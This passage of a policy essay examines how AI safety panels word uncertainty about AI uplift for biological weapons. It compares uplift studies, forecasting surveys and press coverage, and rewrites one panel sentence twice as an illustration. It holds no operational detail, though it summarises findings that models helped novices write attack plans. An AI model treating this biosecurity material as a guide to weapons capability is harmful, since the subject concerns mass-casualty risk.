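Her historical cases may overstate the difficulty for someone today. The Soviet plant was producing a weapon for a state, a larger undertaking than a small group might attempt, and its staff had no AI system to answer questions. But the trial gives her argument some support, because few novices completed the core tasks with or without AI.

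### The argument that the evidence is weak

Peppin and colleagues asked whether researchers had a sound theory of how AI increases biological risk, and whether they had tested it properly. They found four studies of whether chatbots help people plan an attack:

| Study | Participants | Compared with the internet? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | 9 to 12 students | No | Potential for uplift |
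| RAND, 2024 | 45 | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Not stated | Yes | "Minor uplift", significance unclear |

Peppin and colleagues' more lasting objection is that planning is an early step, and an attacker must also make the agent and spread it. They knew of no study that linked better information to success at those later stages. They recommend that researchers analyse every step of an attack, rather than infer the danger from the information a model can provide.

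Their conclusion is stronger than their table supports. A study of 45 people can easily miss a real effect, so the results do not show that the models posed no immediate risk. According to the table's caption, every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, but they list the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear. The evidence is also dated, since a newer model helped people write much better plans in Anthropic's 2025 trial.

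Commercial interests may also matter. Four of the 13 authors worked at the AI developers Cohere or Mistral, or at Cohere's research lab. The studies are also less independent of each other than they look. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific took part in three of the four, and Deloitte, which bought Gryphon in April 2024, later graded the plans in Anthropic's 2025 trial.

The point about the whole chain holds despite these objections, and the laboratory trial strengthened it. But it sets a demanding standard, because nobody can ethically run a study that follows novices all the way to a weapon. A government that waited for such a study would never act.

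Brent and McKelvey ask whether a model can convey what an attacker needs to know, while Peppin and colleagues ask whether anyone has shown that this makes an attack more likely. The answer could be yes to the first question and no to the second. The two groups disagree most directly about whether a beginner with accurate written instructions could do the laboratory work.

### How the panels' wording fits both

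Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 report that "substantial uncertainty remains" over how much AI adds to the danger from biological and chemical weapons. Brent and McKelvey could accept this because it implies that AI does increase the risk, and Peppin and colleagues could accept it because the increase might be tiny. The UN panel similarly writes that AI is lowering the expertise threshold, which suits Brent and McKelvey, and that the extent of the risk is poorly understood, which suits the sceptics.

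If the evidence cannot decide between the two positions, a summary of it should be compatible with both. But the biological section of the 2026 report doesn't include either group's main conclusion. Bengio and colleagues cite Brent and McKelvey only on weak safeguards. They cite Peppin and colleagues three times, once to support the statement that the older uplift studies were small and soon outdated. They therefore use the sceptics' paper to discount the null results the sceptics relied on.

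RAND and Cohere both reviewed the edition, so each side's organisation had a chance to object, though it is unknown whether either did. A minister would have learned more from two sentences that described the dispute over written instructions and named each side.

### Published criticism of the panels

Little of the published criticism of either panel concerns biology. The most relevant comes from Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026). They point out that the UN panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, yet the panel presents a "smoothed broad consensus". They argue that a panel of 40 experts from different disciplines should expect to disagree, and that its value lies in making the disputes visible.

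They also object that the panel relies heavily on developers' evidence after warning about developers assessing their own systems. The same objection applies to the International AI Safety Report's discussion of biology, which relies on Anthropic's account of one model. Their complaint about independence is less specific. The panel named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions and published no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues say explicitly that this is not evidence of undue influence.

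Two other critics argue that the UN panel's neutral tone conceals political choices. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to a definition of AI that leaves out the people who build it. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is still political, even with a promise of "balanced analysis". His argument is close to a charge of false balance, but his subject is economic power. All three articles appeared in Tech Policy Press within two weeks, so they are a narrow sample of opinion.

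Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, recorded the clearest complaint of alarmism in 2024, but he did not mention biology. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that current assessments of biological risk in general exaggerate it because they concentrate on the first stage of making a weapon, but she does not single out the panels. Bengio and colleagues partly avoid this problem by including a diagram of the whole process that marks the steps where AI could help.

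### Do governments cause the hedging?

If government comments make the panels cautious, texts written without government advice should be worded more firmly. Brent and McKelvey's paper fits this idea, but *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, an industry brief from the Frontier Model Forum (July 2026), does not.

The brief is about what could happen when AI agents operate specialised biological software. The forum describes seven ways this might increase the danger, four by making existing capabilities easier to use and three by making worse harms possible. It introduces each with "may" or "could". It states the benefits more firmly, opening the brief with the claim that AI "is rapidly advancing biotechnology". The forum consulted experts from its member companies and elsewhere, but it gives no probabilities and reports no disagreement among the experts.

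| Text | Who wrote it | Role of governments | Claim about risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First full edition, January 2025 (Bengio) | 96 contributing experts | Nominees commented | AI is "lowering some barriers" |
| 2026 edition (Bengio and colleagues) | Over 100 contributing experts | Nominees commented | "Substantial uncertainty remains" |
| Peppin and colleagues | 13 researchers | None mentioned | Current models "do not pose an immediate risk" |
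| Brent and McKelvey | Two researchers | None mentioned | Models are "already capable" of guiding users |
| Frontier Model Forum | An industry body | None mentioned | AI "may substantially lower barriers to entry" |

The industry brief is at least as hedged as the 2026 edition and more hedged than the January 2025 edition, which government nominees commented on. Government involvement therefore cannot fully explain cautious wording, and it does not always prevent a firm claim.

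The number of authors doesn't explain the pattern either, since 13 people signed the sceptical paper's firm conclusion. But they chose to write together, unlike a panel's members, and people who already agree can write plainly. Purpose may also matter, because authors who want a government to act have a reason to sound sure. In a report arguing for particular policies, the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, calls the security risk from AI in biology "equally severe" to its benefits.

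Brent and McKelvey, who wrote without a government panel, also softened one claim and strengthened another between versions. In the June 2025 preprint, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, they wrote that assessments "mistakenly assume" biological weapons require tacit knowledge. In the summary of the December version, they set out to challenge the "importance" of tacit knowledge, which is a weaker claim, but they also added the sentence about models being already capable.

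Five texts are far too few to measure the effect of governments. They also differ in subject, and the industry brief may contain more hedges because it deals mostly with future systems. Companies have their own reasons for caution, such as legal liability, so hedging in an industry text does not show that governments have no effect elsewhere. A proper test would compare drafts of the same passage before and after government nominees commented on it, but neither panel publishes its drafts.

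### What readers made of the wording

Geopolitical Monitor's *Grok Shows the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* attributes to "the report" a finding that AI systems "can already assist non-experts in designing dangerous biological agents". The report is evidently the 2026 edition, because the article also gives that edition's figure of 23 per cent for biological tools with high potential for misuse. The article then calls these "documented capabilities".

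Bengio and colleagues wrote that developers could not rule out their models assisting novices. They also reported that models help novices find and interpret information, so "assist" has some basis. But the 23 per cent refers to the best specialised tools, and the study behind it rated the tools without testing whether non-experts could design anything with them. The article combines these separate findings into a claim that the report does not contain.

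A hedge can also remain in a sentence without affecting how people read it. In *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*, Hiebert describes a scientist who brought the White House a box of ingredients that a chatbot had recommended. This "confirmed", he writes, that anyone online "can now conceivably create their own weapon of mass destruction". A demonstration cannot usefully confirm that something is conceivable, and a reader will probably remember "confirmed" rather than "conceivably". Hiebert was not describing either panel's report, but a minister's advisers read articles like his alongside those reports.

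Some press coverage of the UN report left out biology altogether. *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, lists new dangers in online abuse, disinformation, crime, mental health, loss of control and the environment. The omission is understandable, since the panel's executive summary refers to biological misuse with a single word.

*UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quotes Bengio on malicious users. He said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable. This is another non-exclusion statement, and it is very broad. Science can guarantee the safety of almost no technology, so the statement gives a minister no way to distinguish the risk from AI from other risks.

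### Stating a probability

The most direct remedy is to say how likely the harm is. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They then asked how the answer would change under 13 scenarios about AI capabilities, and if governments and companies took certain precautions.

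These were the median expert's answers, according to the summary in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*:

| Scenario | Annual probability |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% (about 1 in 330) |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% (about 1 in 67) |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
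| The same, with safeguards against misuse of AI and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders | 0.4% |

The last two rows are especially useful to a minister. They suggest that precautions could remove most of the added risk, which she could not learn from "substantial uncertainty remains".

The medians don't show how far the experts disagreed. The 95 per cent intervals on the institute's chart don't show this either, because they indicate only how precisely the survey estimated each median. The later survey by Parry and colleagues, of 77 forecasters, gives the spread of answers to a similar question. The median was again 0.3 per cent, but a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005 per cent (1 in 20,000) and a quarter were at or above 1 per cent. Even the middle half of the answers therefore covers a 200-fold range.

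GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* shows its reasoning more openly. It uses a simple model based on historical cases, expert judgement and comparable events, and puts the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.1 per cent. The estimate rises to 0.6 per cent if AI both raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and shows significant effects in a study of attack planning. A minister who doubts one of these conditions can see which part of the estimate to reject. Six experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar medians, all with high uncertainty.

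### The case against false precision

A figure such as 0.3 per cent is the forecasters' median opinion, though it looks like a measurement, and forecasters have a mixed record. Most participants in the 2025 study thought AI would not match top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Forecasters in the later survey overestimated how much AI would help beginners in the laboratory.

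Virologists did worst on the laboratory question. Their median forecast was that 40 per cent of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, while forecasters with strong general records said 16 per cent. The real figure was about 5 per cent. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain, but this is a reason not to assume that a panel of biologists would give the best estimates.

Conditional forecasts are also easy to misuse. Parry and colleagues ran their survey after o3 had matched the virologists, and their median forecaster still said 0.3 per cent, not the 1.5 per cent a reader might infer from o3's result. Their question also counted a wider range of outbreaks, which would tend to raise the estimate. The respondents were different people and may not have known about o3's result, or the test may have seemed less important once a model had passed it.

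No one can check these forecasts soon. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97 per cent if the true annual risk is 0.3 per cent, and still 86 per cent if it is 1.5 per cent, so a decade without one would hardly help to distinguish the two. Parry and colleagues also counted laboratory accidents as human-caused, so their figure is not the probability of an attack.

These are good reasons not to print a median alone, but weaker reasons to print no number at all. A range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 conveys more doubt than "substantial uncertainty" does, and a panel could print the forecasters' past errors beside it. The minister could then see whether the whole range lies on one side of the level of risk at which she would act.

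The 2026 edition could have done this. The forecasting study came out in July 2025, before the edition's cut-off for evidence, and two of the study's authors, Luca Righetti and Seth Donoughe, informally reviewed the edition.

After Parry and colleagues told forecasters the trial's results and showed them each other's answers, the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent and the range narrowed considerably. Forecasters changed their answers partly because they had learned from the trial, and some may also have moved towards the group. A panel that wants to know what its members think should therefore ask them separately before they discuss the draft.

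### Minority views, confidence ratings and tests

If panels named the people who hold minority views, a minister could see who disagrees and why. This is easy for disputes in the published literature, where a panel can name Brent and McKelvey or Peppin and colleagues instead of writing "some experts". It is harder for disputes inside the panel, because officials may be unable to dissent in public and a specialist may not want to be known as the person who played down a catastrophe. Reporting the number of dissenters without their names would protect them. It would also guard against false balance, because "some members disagree" can describe either one dissenter out of 40 or 19 out of 40.

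Separate confidence ratings would help where the evidence is strong for one claim and weak for another. A panel could state with high confidence that models answer difficult virology questions well, with medium confidence that they help people write plans, and with low confidence that they help beginners in the laboratory. This would follow the chain that Peppin and colleagues want researchers to study. Some readers would take low confidence to mean low probability, as with the IPCC's ratings, so the panel would have to explain the difference each time. Ratings can also become another hedge if the panel doesn't say what results would raise or lower them.

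The fourth remedy is to state what evidence would change the judgement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for uplift studies and practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. Without a threshold agreed in advance, each side can interpret a new trial to suit itself. Parry and colleagues show how a panel might set one. They asked forecasters to suppose that, in a repeat of the laboratory trial, 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. The median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. If half of the AI group succeeded, it rose to 1.3 per cent.

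A clearly worded finding must define its terms. *AI and Biological Risk*, a post on an online forum, predicted that by late 2025 AI would be able to "support human novices" in acquiring and deploying biological weapons. The date is clear, but "support" could mean anything from a useful summary to a working plan, so people can still argue about whether the forecast came true. However, a panel may have to withhold some details of a biological threshold, because saying exactly which abilities matter most could help an attacker.

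### One sentence, rewritten twice

The sentence about "substantial uncertainty" could be much clearer. The two versions below are illustrations, and neither panel has written or approved them. The first uses only evidence that was public before the 2026 edition's cut-off:

> *Illustration 1.* In one company's small trial, people using an AI system without safeguards wrote much better plans for acquiring a biological weapon than people using the internet alone. No one has yet reported results from a large trial of whether AI also helps novices do the laboratory work. We would judge the risk higher if such a trial showed that AI at least doubles novices' success rate, and lower if it ruled out a doubling.

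To sign this, the writers would need to have seen enough of Anthropic's data to trust the comparison. They would also need to check, as far as secrecy allows, that no unpublished trial contradicts it. Agreeing on the doubling would be hardest, since some might find a smaller effect alarming and others might dismiss any result from harmless tasks. They would not need to agree on how likely an attack is.

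This version would have been useful within weeks, when the results of the trial of 153 novices came out. The main result was compatible with anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling, and it met neither condition. The minister would have known that the writers' judgement should not change, regardless of the headlines.

The second version gives a probability and a minority view, and all its numbers are invented:

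> *Illustration 2.* We privately asked the 12 biosecurity specialists who wrote or reviewed this section how much AI has changed the yearly probability of a deliberate epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Nine think AI has raised it by 0.05 to 1 percentage points. The other three think AI has made no real difference so far, because beginners still cannot do the laboratory work.

People could sign this statement without knowing the true probability. The writers would need to know that each specialist had answered the same question before hearing the others' answers, using the same definition of a deliberate epidemic and the same assumption about the risk without AI. They would also need the specialists' permission to publish the count, and some reason to think that these 12 people were not all from one side of the debate. A specialist with access to classified information might have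 to abstain.

The International AI Safety Report's published procedures do not provide for such a poll. The Chair could probably arrange one, since he has the final say over content. He would have to defend the choice of specialists, and some newspapers would surely quote "1 percentage point" without the rest of the sentence.
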